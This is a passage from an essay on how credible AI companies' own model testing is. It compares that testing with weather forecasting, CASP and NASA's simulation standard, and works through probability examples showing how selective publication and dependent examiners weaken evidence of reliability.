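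AI companies mostly test their own models before release. They choose the tests and largely decide which results to publish. Outsiders also test the models, and the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan and Epoch AI have all published unflattering results. But a group that can only test a released model is too late to influence the release. It also can't see the training data, so it may not know whether the model was trained on the test questions.

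| Practice | Who checks | What people outside can see | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | The centre, its rivals and anyone with observations | Forecasts beforehand, scores afterwards | Public embarrassment and a search for the cause |
| Blind protein contest | Independent assessors | Predictions and scores | A low public ranking |
| NASA's simulation standard | The project's engineers and reviewers | Often little, but the decision-maker sees the grades | More evidence, or a decision not to rely on the simulation |
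| AI companies' own tests | Mostly the company's staff | What the company publishes | Mostly whatever the company decides |

Outside checks on AI can be stricter where a regulator controls access to a market, as in Utah's prescription pilot. That pilot covers one narrow task, so failure is much easier to define than for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Evidence and reassurance

A sign of reliability is evidence only if unreliable models are less likely to have it. Suppose half of all new models are good enough for some task. If companies publish a long safety report for 90% of the good models and 80% of the bad ones, a model with a report has a 53% chance of being good, so the report is almost no evidence, however thorough it looks. If instead an outside examiner passes 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones, a model that passes has a 90% chance of being good.

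Even a good examination can mislead if failures are kept secret. A company might hire five such examiners, one after another, and publish only a pass. If the examiners' mistakes are independent, a bad model then has a 41% chance of passing at least once, and a good one is almost certain to. The chance that a model with a published pass is good drops from 90% to 71%, even though each examiner is as careful as before. CASP avoids this problem because the organisers hold the answers and see every submission, including the bad ones.

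The examiner's independence matters for the same reason. An examiner who needs the company's permission to test its next model has a motive to be lenient. If the examiner therefore passes half of the bad models, a model that passes has only a 64% chance of being good. An examiner whom the company neither pays nor chooses has less reason to be lenient, and leniency is easier to catch if other people can repeat the test.

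Other features of an institution mostly reassure people without being evidence that its model is reliable. A large safety team, a famous name or a published set of principles may reflect real care, but a company with an unreliable model can have them too. They become evidence when they affect what the company does, for instance if the safety team can stop a release and outsiders can find out whether it ever has.

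A mark of quality that is good evidence for one claim can also be poor evidence for another. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, notes that scientists have a history of taking such marks out of context and using them for unsuitable purposes, and warns that automated tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this. A high rank in a protein contest is good evidence about protein structures but very little evidence about a drug's safety. Similarly, a company's excellent score on a mathematics benchmark is weak evidence of how its agents treat other people's files.

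Penalties for failure give companies a reason to build better models, but also a reason not to look for faults, or not to report them, if no one else is looking. Weather centres can't hide a bad forecast, because anyone can compare it with the weather that follows. A company's good results are easier to believe if it would have had to publish bad ones. Where outsiders can't check a model as they can a weather forecast, a rule that requires companies to report all their results has to give outsiders some way to discover unreported ones.
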